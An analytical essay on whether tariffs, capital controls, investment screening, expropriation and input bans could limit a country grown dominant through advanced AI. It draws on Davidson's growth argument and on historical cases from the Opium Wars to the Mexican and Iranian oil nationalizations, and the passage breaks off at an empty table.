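# Expropriation, capital controls and tariffs as defenses against a dominant AI economy

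## How a country's share of the world economy grows, and what other states can block

Governments have long used expropriation, capital controls and tariffs, mostly peacefully, to limit the influence of stronger foreign economies. In an expropriation, the state takes foreign-owned property, with or without paying for it. Mexico expropriated foreign oil companies in 1938. Capital controls restrict the money and investment that may cross a border, and governments use a form of them today when they review foreign bids for technology firms. A tariff is a tax on imports. A country far ahead in artificial intelligence might become economically dominant without attacking anyone, so it matters whether these tools would work against it.

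Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, made that case in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, August 2025). He starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to make complete world domination possible. The obvious way to get one is military, but Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI (the leader) could get one by growth alone, "without acting aggressively towards other countries and without breaking any international norms".

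### Davidson's argument

Countries have lately doubled their output about every thirty years. As long as they all grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. Davidson thinks this would end with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the mental work people do and, through robots, the physical work too. Today a country can turn output into more machines, but it can't quickly turn output into more workers. With AGI, it could spend output on chips and robots that do the work of people, and the extra output would pay for more chips and robots. Growth would then speed up as the economy expands, which economists call superexponential growth. A larger economy would grow faster than a smaller one, widening the gap between them until, in the limit, the leader produced more than 99% of world output.

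Countries that trade freely grow together, so a whole trading bloc pulls ahead rather than a single country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson therefore adds the condition that the leader, or its bloc, must already produce more than half of world output. It could then stop trading with everyone else and still outgrow them. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

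To argue that a single country could outgrow the rest of the world, Davidson relies on a comparison with Britain, whose share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, according to a footnote in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* The United States already produces a quarter of world output, so its share cannot rise eightfold. Davidson instead multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3, which the Forethought newsletter gives as 72% of world output. The same calculation for China, starting from 1:4, gives two thirds.

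The conversion is fair enough, since the ratio of Britain's output to the rest of the world's rose from 1:99 to 8:92, a little more than eightfold. The comparison is weaker in other respects, because Britain's rise took four centuries and still left 92% of world output elsewhere. It therefore offers no evidence of how other states treat a country whose share approaches half.

Shares of world output have changed a lot in peacetime, though usually slowly. According to the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a paper by the US president's economic staff, the European Union's share fell from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025 because emerging markets grew faster and Germany and many other members grew slowly. The council asks whether AI will bring a second "Great Divergence", the first being the gap that opened between industrializing countries and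 the rest. The paper largely leaves out AGI, and the forecasts it collects for narrower AI would not bring the leader near half of world output. The highest is a 45% gain in American GDP after ten years. If the United States gained that much and other countries gained nothing, the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's would rise from 1:3 to 1.45:3, giving it about a third of the total. Davidson's scenario, by contrast, requires AI that replaces human labor nearly everywhere.

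He calls the piece "speculative and tentative" and notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed growth up much. He thinks the leader "likely could" outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology, and he is unsure whether it would make that effort. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a later report for the research organization RAND, Sytsma (2026) simulated a leading and a following bloc under thousands of combinations of assumptions. Copying and slow investment closed the gap in some runs, while a modest lead compounded into extreme dominance in others. The follower benefited far more from acting while the gap was small.

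Davidson answers four objections: trade, the leader's dependence on foreign suppliers, copying, and the fear that members of a winning bloc might later turn on one another. He sets aside intervention by force and gives little space to what other states might do short of it, such as taxing the leader's services or seizing its factories. In the comments on the forum LessWrong, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, argued that even a small country with a head start of months or years could outgrow everyone, provided that nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. He doubted that an embargo would be enough, which depends on how much industry and raw material a country needs to get a robot economy going.

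### Output and income

A country's share of the world economy can mean its share of world output or of world income, and the defenses affect the two differently. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures output, which is what people and machines produce inside a country's borders, whoever owns the machines. Gross national income (GNI) measures what the country's residents earn, including their profits from abroad but excluding the profits foreigners make in the country.

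Suppose the leading country produces 400 units a year, Germany 100 and all other countries 400. A company from the leading country then builds a robot factory in Germany that adds 100 units. German workers and suppliers get 30, and the owners get 70 as profit.

| | Leader's share of output | Leader's share of income | Germany's share of output | Germany's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the factory | 44% | 44% | 11% | 11% |
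| Factory running, profit untaxed | 40% | 47% | 20% | 13% |
| Germany takes 20 of the profit in tax | 40% | 45% | 20% | 15% |
| Germany seizes the factory and keeps it running | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20% |

The leader's share of world output falls because the factory is in Germany, but its share of world income rises. If its companies built three more factories like it in other countries, the leader would have 31% of world output and 52% of world income.

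Davidson thinks American AI would mostly direct production abroad, because most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. His example is AI giving instructions to German workers in German factories. Who keeps the profit would then depend on competition between AI companies. A single company could charge monopoly prices and take most of the gains, while competition among several might leave most of them to the German firms. Davidson leaves open whether American companies could eventually buy most of the world's physical capital.

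In the comments under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson says the new robots would be made in Europe, though American companies might still capture the profits. Kokotajlo replies that European colonizers also built factories, mines and railroads in Africa, the Americas and India, and that this did not change who came out ahead. Davidson calls the analogy "chilling", but points out that what American companies make in Germany counts as German GDP and that the German government can tax it. Kokotajlo then grants that other countries would collect a good part of the profits if the country with the most advanced AI *allowed* them to tax.

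Both have a point, and they differ because one concerns output and the other income. A government can tax, regulate or seize what is produced inside its borders, while income is what the owners can spend and reinvest. If a leading country's dominance consisted mainly of income from abroad, much of its wealth would be within reach of other governments, and it would keep that wealth only as long as they left it alone or it could stop them from interfering. Models based on output don't capture this. The "income gap" in Sytsma's simulations is a gap in output per person, which does not separate out the profits that one bloc earns inside the other.

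### Three routes and the defenses against them

A country can enlarge its share of the world economy by producing more at home, selling more abroad, or owning more abroad. Producing more at home raises its shares of both world output and world income. The Council of Economic Advisers cites figures showing that private investors put $109 billion into AI in the United States in 2024, against $9 billion in China, which ranked second. Sales abroad overlap with home production, since exports come from domestic factories and data centers, but unlike domestic sales they need a foreign government's consent. The council describes the Trump administration as "establishing global dominance through technology exports", which is a plan to sell more abroad. Owning more abroad raises the country's income, but the output stays in the host country.

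Davidson puts the world's stock of productive capital at roughly $400 trillion, so a buyer spending $1 trillion a year would need two centuries to acquire half of it, even if the stock never grew. To reach that share sooner, an AI leader would have to build new capital abroad or earn enough to spend far more than $1 trillion a year.

| Defense | Route it touches | Leader's share of output | Leader's share of income |
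|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff | Sales abroad | Lower, by lost exports | Lower, by lost exports |
| Digital services tax or ban | Sales abroad, including services that arrive as data | Lower if sales fall | Lower |
| Ownership limits and investment screening | New ownership abroad | No direct effect | Stops rising through new holdings |
| Limits on sending profits out | Returns on existing ownership | No direct effect | Unchanged on paper, but owners cannot bring the money home |
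| Expropriation | Existing ownership abroad | No direct effect | Lower, by lost profits |
| Withholding inputs | Production at home | Lower until the leader finds a substitute | Lower until the leader finds a substitute |

Only the last defense directly affects the leader's production at home. If the leader could grow using only its own land, energy and customers, the other defenses would deprive it of extra income and do little else.

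Tariffs were designed for goods that pass through customs, but AI services arrive as data. From 1998, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) jointly promised not to charge duties on "electronic transmissions". The promise lapsed in March 2026 because Brazil and Türkiye would extend it by only two years, while the United States wanted it to run to the end of 2030. The WTO's General Council met in October 2026 but did not revive it (McLoone 2026, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*). Jose (2026), in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*, does not expect a rush of new duties, because they are hard to administer. Two overlapping efforts, one by 67 members and one by 23, aim to keep digital trade duty-free among the participants. A state outside those groups, and free of similar promises in its other trade deals, now has the legal room to put a tariff on foreign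 AI services, but no WTO member has ever charged such a duty, so it would have no working example to copy.

Governments that wanted money from foreign digital companies have mostly used digital services taxes. These tax the revenue a company earns from users in the country, whether or not it has an office there. France introduced one in 2019, at 3%. A government can also ban a service outright, as India did with the Chinese video app TikTok in 2020. Such measures matter more to countries with no AI industry of their own than to the leading country, which can tax its AI companies at home. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* counts 193 countries that have no developer of the most advanced AI to tax or regulate.

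Capital controls can restrict money entering a country, as a cap on foreign ownership of a telephone company does, or money leaving it. From 2019, for example, Argentina required companies to get its central bank's permission before sending dividends abroad. National accountants credit a foreign subsidiary's profits to the owner's country even when the money stays in the subsidiary's country. A rule like Argentina's therefore doesn't reduce the leader's measured income, but it does limit what the owners can do with that income.

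Investment screening is a capital control that officials apply case by case. They review a foreign purchase and can block it or attach conditions. On April 27, 2026, China's planning agency prohibited the American company Meta from buying Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user), and ordered the parties to unwind the deal. Chan, Leung and Chan (2026), in *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, report that Manus was based in Singapore, that its website already described it as part of Meta, and that the agency's statement was one line long. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, thinks this is probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under review rules that took effect in 2021. Ordering companies to undo a purchase that has apparently closed comes close to the next defense on the list.

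Expropriation is the seizure of property that foreigners already own. It is usually called nationalization when the state itself becomes the owner. In June 2025, Niger nationalized the uranium mine Somaïr, which was majority-owned by the French company Orano. A seized mine still has its ore, but a factory that depends on an AI service run from the leader's data centers might stop on the day of the seizure. In that case, the last row of the German example is too favorable to Germany.

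A laggard (any state behind the leader that is trying to limit the leader's weight) can also refuse to sell something the leader needs. Chips require gallium and germanium, and China banned exports of both to the United States in December 2024, then suspended the ban the following November. Other countries that could refuse include the Netherlands, home of ASML, whose lithography machines print the most advanced chips. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, an interview recorded in June 2026, describes such inputs as the main bargaining asset of countries that will not lead in AI, but an imperfect one, because the United States would still hold more leverage and would have a reason to rebuild the missing industries at home. The United States has also tried to win over countries that hold these inputs. Its AI supply-chain partnership, Pax Silica, includes Japan, a major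 maker of chip equipment.

A foreign company can avoid a tariff by building a plant inside the country that imposes it. That country then has foreign-owned production instead of imports, but it can screen the investment beforehand and expropriate the plant afterwards. A lagging country that relies on only one of these defenses may just change how the leading economy enters its own.

### The scale of coercion

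Every defense reduces the leader's gains, so the leader has a motive to remove it. Coercion means making a state drop a defense by harming that state or threatening to. The mildest common form is trade retaliation, in which the leader puts tariffs on the laggard's exports until the laggard repeals its tax. Sanctions are more severe and may freeze a state's assets or cut its banks off from the leader's currency. Covert action is more severe still, and consists of secret attempts to change a policy or a government through bribery, sabotage or a coup. Armed force, from naval blockade to invasion, is the most severe form.

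Davidson's claim sets two tests, no aggression and no broken norms, and some actions on this scale pass one but not the other. A coup fails both. A retaliatory tariff that the WTO has authorized breaks no norm and is arguably not aggression. Without WTO approval, the same tariff is still hardly an attack, but it breaks a trade rule. The norm against duties on digital services is weak because the 1998 promise was a political declaration outside the WTO's enforceable agreements. Jose notes that members could not take countermeasures over a breach of that promise alone, so a leading country that punished such a duty could not have cited the promise as its authority.

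The hardest cases to classify are milder than trade retaliation. Davidson's leader gets good terms because it produces more than half of world output and so loses less than its partners if trade breaks down. Whether its threat to stop trading is coercion or ordinary bargaining depends on the definition of coercion, and Davidson's route is peaceful only if the threat counts as bargaining. AI services raise the same question. If the leader's company cuts off the German factory after a tax dispute, Germany is harmed, but the company may only have ended a contract.

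Whether the leading country would have to coerce others depends on what counts as coercion. If only armed force counts, it could retaliate against dozens of digital taxes, win every time, and still have outgrown the rest of the world peacefully. If any threat of harm counts, it would almost certainly have to coerce, because governments threaten tariffs over much smaller stakes. The distinction matters less to a small state that is falling behind, since a tariff threat can make it give up a tax as completely as military force can. Britain, Davidson's own precedent, did use armed force during its rise, when it fought a war with China whose settlement took away China's control of its own tariff.

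## China's treaty tariffs: trade barriers removed by war, 1839 to 1860

From 1757, more than eighty years before Britain went to war with China, the ruling Qing dynasty let Western merchants trade at only one port, Canton (now Guangzhou). According to Keller and Shiue's *China's Foreign Trade and Investment, 1800-1950* (2020), a foreign merchant could deal only with a state-appointed guild, the Co-Hong, whose members answered for his customs duties and his crew's behavior. He had to live in a special quarter outside the city, leave for Macau when the four-month trading season ended, and stay away from Qing officials. The emperors made money from this trade but worried about foreigners interfering in China, so they kept it small and supervised. In modern terms, these rules combined import licensing with something close to a ban on foreign investment.

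In 1793, Britain's envoy, Lord Macartney, asked the Qianlong emperor for more ports, a trading post in the capital, Peking, and lower duties. The emperor refused, and Britain did not fight over it. British merchants disliked the rules but kept trading because it was profitable. Macartney's instructions even allowed him to accept a ban on British opium if China insisted on one as part of a commercial treaty.

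By the 1830s Britain relied on opium from British India to help pay for the large amount of tea it bought from China, since few ordinary Chinese people could afford British goods. Chinese opium imports had grown tenfold between 1773 and the early 1820s. The drug was illegal in China, but smugglers sold it openly. After debating whether to legalize and tax it, the Qing court chose to enforce the ban. In 1839 the emperor's commissioner in Canton, Lin Zexu, seized about 1,000 tons of opium from British traders and destroyed it. The traders demanded compensation, and the British government sent a fleet.

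The seizure of opium, not a tariff, therefore triggered the war. Lin's action was closer to expropriation without compensation, although the goods were contraband and most governments today would call it law enforcement. The tariff became part of the peace terms, when Britain used its victory to settle complaints dating from Macartney's time.

### What the treaties fixed

British forces took Canton, moved up the coast, captured Shanghai and reached the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Peking. China gave in and signed the Treaty of Nanjing in 1842, agreeing to open four more ports, cede Hong Kong and pay 21 million silver dollars. The treaty and the agreements that followed limited duties to about 5% of a good's value and placed foreigners in China under the laws of their own countries. The treaty barely mentions opium, and Keller and Shiue conclude that Britain mainly wanted access to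 the Chinese market. Sir Henry Pottinger, who negotiated the treaty, claimed that all the mills of Lancashire could not make enough stockings for a single Chinese province.

The United States and France obtained similar treaties in 1844. Chinese officials were slow to carry out the terms, and in 1856 they arrested the crew of the *Arrow*, a Chinese-owned ship registered in Hong Kong. Britain treated the arrests as grounds for a second war, and France joined it after a Chinese magistrate executed a French missionary. China accepted the Treaty of Tianjin in 1858 but resisted ratifying it until a British and French army occupied Peking in 1860. The settlement opened more ports, let foreign ships onto the Yangtze River and legalized opium. In principle, it also meant that foreign goods would be taxed once on entry and not again inland, so China could not make up for the low tariff with internal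 taxes.

China regained control of its tariff only around 1930. One reason it took so long was the "most-favored-nation" clause in the treaties, which entitled each foreign power to the best terms China gave any other. If a single power refused a higher tariff, the rest could claim its lower rate, so China had to win over all of them. The United States agreed to tariff autonomy in 1928 and Japan, the last major holdout, in 1930. In the meantime China could not even keep the rate at 5%, because most duties were fixed sums per unit of goods. When prices rose, the real rate fell, and China needed foreign consent to restore it. From 1854 Europeans also supervised the Chinese customs service, which left officials little room to charge more than the treaties allowed.

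Keller and Shiue find that Western influence brought China's economy significant benefits, some of them far from the treaty ports. That finding covers the combined effect of new ports, foreign courts, customs administration and imported goods, so it does not show that China gained from losing the power to set its own tariff, which it might have used to protect new industries.

### The Ottoman Empire and Japan

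Other states signed similar treaties without losing a war first. In 1838 the Ottoman Empire agreed with Britain to abolish its trading monopolies and to charge a total of 5% on imports. The sultan needed British support against Muhammad Ali, the governor of Egypt, whose army had beaten his a few years earlier. The treaty also appealed to the sultan because it threatened the monopolies that financed Muhammad Ali. Two years later the British navy helped drive the Egyptians out of Syria. In exchange, the Ottomans gave up the freedom to set their own tariff, and when they raised the import duty to 8% in 1861, they did so through another treaty.

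Russia refused to trade on such terms. Gallagher and Robinson (1953) point out in *The Imperialism of Free Trade* that Britain valued Russian grain but could not force free trade on Russia, so it tried to develop Ottoman grain instead.

Townsend Harris, the American consul, used the war in China to press Japan for a treaty. He warned Japanese officials that British and French fleets would soon arrive from China with harsher demands, and in July 1858 they signed a treaty with the United States. Britain, France, Russia and the Netherlands obtained theirs within months. The American treaty still allowed Japan a 20% duty on most imports. In 1864 British, French, Dutch and American warships shelled the forts of a rebellious domain that had fired on foreign ships, and in 1865 a fleet anchored near Osaka to press for concessions. A new convention in 1866 cut nearly all of Japan's duties to about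 5%. Japan regained full control of its tariff in 1911, and later in the century it added strict controls on foreign investment.

### Why force was cheap

Britain sent about 19,000 men to the First Opium War, many of them from the Indian Army, against more than 200,000 Chinese troops. Fighting killed about 3,100 Chinese and 87 of the British force, though disease killed many more of the British force. Steamships gave Britain much of its advantage because they could enter shallow rivers and tow sailing warships against wind and current.

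Geography also helped Britain, because its warships could reach the port that handled Western trade and, after sailing up the Yangtze, much of the capital's food supply. Britain could therefore pressure the Qing court without conquering the interior. China had no ally to help it. The indemnity included 12 million dollars that covered much of Britain's war costs.

Britain's demands were also easy to enforce. A tariff cap applies at the ports, where a few gunboats and foreign customs inspectors could make sure China kept to it. Britain had no wish to rule China, so it suited Britain for the Qing government to keep running the country. Occupying China would have cost far more than its trade was worth.

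China resisted more effectively in the second war. In 1859 its forts on the river approach to Tianjin drove off a British squadron and sank several gunboats. This forced Britain and France to return the next year with a much larger army, but it did not prevent China's defeat.

### Did Britain fight for its traders?

Historians disagree about how typical the wars with China were. Gallagher and Robinson rejected the older view that British governments of the mid-nineteenth century cared little for empire because free trade had made it unnecessary. They argued that Britain followed a single policy throughout the century, "extending control informally if possible and formally if necessary". The most common informal method was a free-trade treaty, made with a weaker state or imposed on it. On their account, Britain used its power when a region's government did not provide satisfactory conditions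 for trade or strategy and was weak enough to be pressured. The United States was too strong for this. British investors hoped to turn the Midwest into a dependent economy, but American industrialists campaigned successfully for tariffs and Britain could not stop them.

D. C. M. Platt (1968), in *The Imperialism of Free Trade: Some Reservations*, replied that this credits mid-century ministers with an idea of government's duties that became common only later. Platt argued that ministers rarely used force on behalf of traders. In his view, they wanted British merchants to have fair and equal access to foreign markets, and then expected them to look after themselves.

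Parts of the Chinese settlement fit Platt's account. American and French merchants could use the new ports too, and they paid the same low duties as British ones. The wars were also controversial in London. In 1840 a motion against the government's handling of China failed in the House of Commons by only nine votes. In 1857 the Commons condemned the attack that followed the *Arrow* affair, and the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, called an election and won. But Britain fought two wars in twenty years, which is hard to describe as leaving merchants to look after themselves. In *Deadly Dreams*, a history of the second war, J. Y. Wong (1998) calls the export of British manufactures to China "an overriding consideration" for British policymakers.

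John Darwin, in *Widening the Gap*, accepts that Britain used force to open markets but doubts that it had a consistent policy. He describes a series of U-turns, driven by party politics, money and officials on the spot who ignored their orders. He calls the idea that Britain dominated the world "an historical fantasy". He thinks British power reached as far as it did in East Asia mainly because China and Japan were militarily weak and the European powers restrained one another. When merchants demanded a more aggressive policy in China in the 1870s, the Foreign Office could dismiss their demands.

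The two sides disagree largely about motives, and they agree on more of the facts than their conclusions suggest. Whatever its reasons, Britain used force against states that its navy could reach and defeat, and tolerated the tariffs of those it could not. The comparison of all the defenses covers how far this pattern holds in later cases. If Platt is right, though, an economic leader may fight very few wars for trade and still deter many weaker states, because they have seen what happened to one of them, as Japan had when Harris warned it.

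### What force gained

British manufacturers gained little from the first war. Karl Marx's *Articles on China* quotes an 1852 report by Mitchell, a British agent at Canton, who found that Britain sold more of its own manufactures to China in 1843 than in 1850, despite four new ports and hundreds of miles of newly opened coast. In 1844 Mitchell had sent priced samples of Chinese cloth to England. His correspondents told him that Manchester could not make such cloth at those prices, let alone ship it to China. Chinese farming families wove it at home in their spare time, and it lasted longer than the lighter British fabrics. Darwin adds that foreign merchants could not get far inland without Chinese intermediaries, who controlled trade there.

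Sales grew faster after the second war, as the official British trade returns show:

| Year | British exports to China and Hong Kong | All British exports | China and Hong Kong's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850 | £1.6 million | £71 million | 2.2% |
| 1856 | £2.2 million | £116 million | 1.9% |
| 1860 | £5.3 million | £136 million | 3.9% |
| 1866 | £7.5 million | £189 million | 4.0% |

The second settlement may have helped British exports, since the share going to China and Hong Kong doubled in ten years. It is hard to say how much it helped, because the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war that had devastated some of China's richest provinces, ended in 1864, and that would have helped trade under any tariff. For 1870, *China and Its Open Ports*, a nineteenth-century survey, puts British exports to China without Hong Kong at £6.1 million, or 3.1% of the £200 million total in an export table from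 *The Pamphlet Collection of Sir Robert Stout*.

These sums are too small to explain much of Britain's place in the world economy. Britain's national income in 1870 was roughly £1 billion, so sales to China were about 0.6% of it, or less than 1% with Hong Kong included. Even if force had created all those sales, and the workers who made the goods would otherwise have produced nothing, Britain's share of world output without the wars would have been about 7.9% instead of 8%. Most British exports went to places that Britain could not have opened by force. Europe and the Americas each took 40% in 1840, according to Darwin, and together they still took about two thirds around 1880. Asia took about a fifth from the 1860s, and much of that went to India, which Britain ruled.

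The main complication is that these figures leave out opium, which came from India and so was not a British export. Darwin notes that opium was India's largest export until the 1880s and supplied 17% of the Indian government's revenue in 1860–61. India in turn paid for about two thirds of the empire's standing army in peacetime. Mitchell reported that the trade between India and China, which was mostly opium, had grown about as fast before the 1842 treaty as after it. The treaty therefore probably didn't speed the trade up, but much of the opium revenue would have disappeared if Britain had accepted Lin's ban and China had managed to enforce it. On this reading, Britain gained more from using force to protect its existing trade than from using it to open a new market.

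British sales in China in the 1840s were disappointing partly because of the goods Britain had to offer. Removing a trade barrier increases sales only if the barrier was limiting them, and in China competition from cheap local cloth limited British sales more than the Canton rules had. An AI leader whose services cost far less than the local alternative would gain more from forcing a market open than Manchester's cloth makers did.

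## Mexico in 1938 and Iran in 1951: two oil seizures and two responses

Taking back a seized oil industry by force is harder than holding China to a low tariff was, because it requires occupying and running the wells, pipelines and refineries. Mexico seized its foreign-owned oil industry in 1938, and Iran did the same in 1951. Both governments promised compensation, and the companies responded with boycotts. Mexico kept its oil, but in Iran a coup organized by the United States and Britain overthrew the prime minister, and foreign companies returned to run the fields.

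### The owners and their terms

Royal Dutch Shell controlled the Mexican Eagle Company, which produced over 60% of Mexico's oil. American firms, including Standard Oil of New Jersey, produced about 30%, according to *Mexican Expropriation of Foreign Oil, 1938*, a summary by the US State Department's Office of the Historian. In Iran, the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company (now BP) ran almost the whole industry under a concession, a long-term right to extract and sell oil, that was due to expire in 1993. The British government had bought 51% of the company's shares just before the First World War, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Oil Nationalism, the Oil Industry and Energy Security Concerns*, so any dispute with the company also involved Britain.

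Between 1945 and 1950 Anglo-Iranian made about £250 million in profit and paid Iran about £90 million in royalties. The royalties were about a quarter of the combined total, and less than the company paid in British tax. In December 1950 neighboring Saudi Arabia obtained half the profits of the American companies that produced its oil, which made Iran's terms look even worse.

Mexico's share is harder to state because the two sides disagreed about the profits. For 1936 the companies reported $3.7 million, while the government calculated $15.4 million and accused them of hiding profits in the prices they charged their own affiliates. The economic historian Noel Maurer (2011) puts oil taxes at more than 30% of the value of crude output by 1931 in *The Empire Struck Back*. Over two thirds of those taxes came from import duties and taxes on domestic sales, mostly of gasoline, and the tax burden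 on crude oil fell after 1922.

The American companies in Mexico had little left to defend. Output fell every year from 1921 to 1933 as salt water got into the fields, and only Mexican Eagle's Poza Rica field looked promising. Anglo-Iranian had far more at stake, including the world's largest refinery, at Abadan near the head of the Persian Gulf.

### The decrees

Mexico's seizure grew out of a labor dispute. In November 1936 the oil workers' union demanded higher pay and control over nearly all hiring. The federal labor board awarded it $7.3 million a year, and the Supreme Court upheld the award in March 1938. The companies offered $6.5 million if they could keep control of staffing, but the union expected that to mean large layoffs. The companies then refused to carry out the award, partly, in Maurer's view, to discourage unions and governments in places such as Venezuela from making similar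 demands. Workers began seizing loading terminals and shutting pipelines, and on March 18 President Lázaro Cárdenas announced the expropriation.

Mexico's 1938 expropriation decree cited the oil companies' refusal to accept the labor award. It left out several American firms that owned wells but had no employees. The American ambassador reported that Mexico promised to pay in cash within ten years, out of the production of the seized fields (*The Ambassador in Mexico (Daniels) to the Secretary of State*).

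The British government rejected this explanation. In a note printed in full in Hansard (1938), the record of Parliament's debates, it argued that Mexico's real motive was a political desire to own the oilfields permanently. Maurer instead blames a labor dispute that got out of control. The timing supports him, because the constitution had claimed underground resources for the state since 1917 and Cárdenas had been president since 1934 without seizing the industry. Both may be partly right, because the dispute gave Mexico a reason to do something already popular.

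In Iran the demand for nationalization came from parliament and street protests. General Ali Razmara, the prime minister, spoke against it in March 1951, and an assassin killed him four days later. Parliament passed the nationalization law that month and then chose Mohammad Mossadegh, who had led the campaign, as prime minister. The implementing law allowed the government to set aside up to a quarter of its net oil revenue for compensation. Anglo-Iranian had offered Razmara half the profits a few weeks before his death, but he had not made it public.

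### The boycotts

The companies stopped buying and shipping Mexican oil, and Britain officially boycotted it. Mexico's oil exports fell by half, and Nazi Germany became the main customer. The companies sued to recover cargoes, with little success. American, Belgian and Dutch courts refused to help them, and a French appeals court made Mexican Eagle compensate distributors who had waited ten months for their oil. American traders then arranged to barter the oil to Germany and Italy. The war soon interrupted trade with Germany, but by then Mexican demand was growing fast, and the new state company, Pemex, turned to the home market. In 1941 Mexico still produced 117,520 barrels a day (De La Garza Cárdenas, 1943, *Petroleum Production in Mexico during 1942*), about nine tenths of its 1937 output.

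Iran did far worse than Mexico. Its output fell from about 666,000 barrels a day in 1950 to about 20,000 in 1952. Anglo-Iranian threatened to sue anyone who bought the nationalized oil, and the other large oil companies, which had concessions of their own to protect and controlled most of the world's tankers, stayed away. The British staff who had run the Abadan refinery left in October 1951. Britain also restricted Iran's use of its sterling and stopped exports of goods such as sugar and steel.

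Legal action helped Anglo-Iranian little more than it had helped Mexican Eagle. Miller (1983), in *Multinational petroleum corporations and governments*, stresses how hard it was for the company to get a court to hear its complaints. In 1952 British aircraft forced the tanker *Rose Mary*, carrying Iranian oil, into the British colony of Aden, where a court awarded the cargo to Anglo-Iranian. Courts in Italy and Japan later ruled for the buyers. By then the boycott had done most of its damage, because few buyers would risk a lawsuit when they could get oil elsewhere.

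Buyers of Iranian oil could replace it with oil from neighboring countries. Between 1950 and 1952, Kuwait's output rose from about 344,000 to 747,000 barrels a day and Saudi Arabia's from about 547,000 to 825,000. Together they added slightly more than Iran had lost. Anglo-Iranian owned half of the company that produced Kuwait's oil, so it replaced much of its Iranian supply with Kuwaiti oil.

### The governments

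On April 8, 1938, Britain asked Mexico to return Mexican Eagle's properties, and Mexico refused four days later. In May Britain demanded an overdue payment on an older debt and added remarks about Mexico's finances. Mexico paid, then broke off relations by closing its legation in London on May 14, and Britain withdrew its minister the same day, according to a government statement to the Commons in Hansard. The break lasted until October 1941. Jayne (1998), in *Diplomacy of expropriation*, explains that Britain took such a hard line because it depended entirely on overseas oil, war seemed close, and officials wanted to show other countries that Mexico's policy had failed.

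Punishing Mexico strengthened the bargaining position of other oil producers. Venezuela gained from the exclusion of Mexican oil and would have objected to its return, so Britain could not easily compromise with Mexico. According to Maurer, British worries about Iran also led to extra royalty payments there, starting with $6.6 million in 1939.

On March 30, 1938, U.S. Secretary of State Cordell Hull publicly accepted Mexico's right to expropriate but insisted on fair compensation. He took a harder position in 1940 in *The Secretary of State to the Mexican Ambassador (Castillo Nájera)*, saying that an expropriation was legal only with "adequate, effective and prompt compensation" and proposing arbitration. Later disputes over Venezuelan oil concerned what such a standard requires.

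Washington also put economic pressure on Mexico by suspending its purchases of Mexican silver and lowering the price it supported from 45 to 43 cents an ounce. Silver had supplied 24% of the Mexican government's revenue in 1936, twice as much as oil taxes, and Maurer treats the measure as a serious blow. If Mexico could still sell its silver at the lower price, however, it lost only about 4% of that income. The Office of the Historian gives a milder account, in which the ambassador asked Mexico to treat Hull's note as undelivered and the Treasury's opposition later forced Hull to back down.

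British ministers discussed plans to land troops in Iran and seize Abadan. The Truman administration would not support an invasion, partly because it feared that Soviet troops would then enter northern Iran, using a 1921 treaty as a pretext. According to cabinet minutes from September 27, 1951, Prime Minister Clement Attlee thought Britain could not risk a break with the United States over the matter. Britain evacuated its staff a week later.

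Britain had also gone to the International Court of Justice. On July 22, 1952, the court ruled by nine votes to five, with the British judge in the majority, that it lacked jurisdiction. Iran had accepted the court's authority only over disputes about treaties, and the court held that the concession was a contract between a government and a company, not a treaty.

American attempts to mediate failed largely over compensation. Britain wanted the company to be able to claim the profits it would have earned under the concession, while Mossadegh feared a debt that would consume Iran's oil income for decades. Iran broke off relations with Britain in October 1952, which forced British intelligence officers out of the country. They took their plan for a coup to the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), and President Eisenhower, who took office in January 1953, was more receptive to it than Truman had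 been.

The CIA set aside $1 million in April 1953 and, with British help, paid journalists, politicians and organizers of street crowds. The shah, Iran's monarch, signed a decree dismissing Mossadegh, but fled the country after the first attempt to enforce it failed on the night of August 15. On August 19 crowds and army units took Tehran for General Fazlollah Zahedi, whom the shah had named prime minister. An internal CIA history, parts of which became public in 2013, describes the coup as "an act of U.S. foreign policy". Some historians, including the former Iranian diplomat Darioush Bayandor, attribute the events of August 19 more to Iranian clerics and officers. Mossadegh had also lost support because of the boycott by then, which makes it hard to say what the CIA's money achieved by itself.

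### The settlements

In Mexico, Sinclair Oil broke the American companies' united front in 1940 by accepting $8 million and discounted crude. In November 1941, less than three weeks before Pearl Harbor, the two governments agreed that one expert from each country would value the remaining American properties. The experts set the value at $23,995,991 in April 1942, and Mexico paid about $29 million with interest. On the night of the seizure, AP had put the investments of all 17 companies at $400 million. Time's *Oil Gram of Flesh* reported that American oilmen felt their government had sold them out.

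Maurer thinks the expropriated oil companies did well in Mexico. In 1938 dollars, Jersey Standard had paid about $19.2 million for its Mexican assets and got back about $19.4 million. Britain settled in 1947 for $81.5 million, and Mexico had paid $132.8 million by 1962. Those payments were worth $43.6 million in 1938 dollars, while Mexican Eagle's shares had been worth only $12.2 million in 1936. The share prices may understate what the company lost, since investors already knew about Mexico's claim to the subsoil and Poza Rica's output later grew enormously. The US government also pressured Mexico to pay by letting it know that new loans depended on a settlement with Britain.

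Mexico gained control of its oil but little immediate income. In the first eight years after the seizure, real government revenue from oil, excluding gasoline and import taxes, exceeded its earlier level only in 1941. By 1944 oil workers earned about as much in real terms as they had in 1937.

Under Iran's 1954 settlement, the National Iranian Oil Company nominally owned the oil and the refinery, but a consortium of foreign companies ran them and split the profits equally with Iran.

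| Company | Share of the consortium, 1954 |
|---|---|
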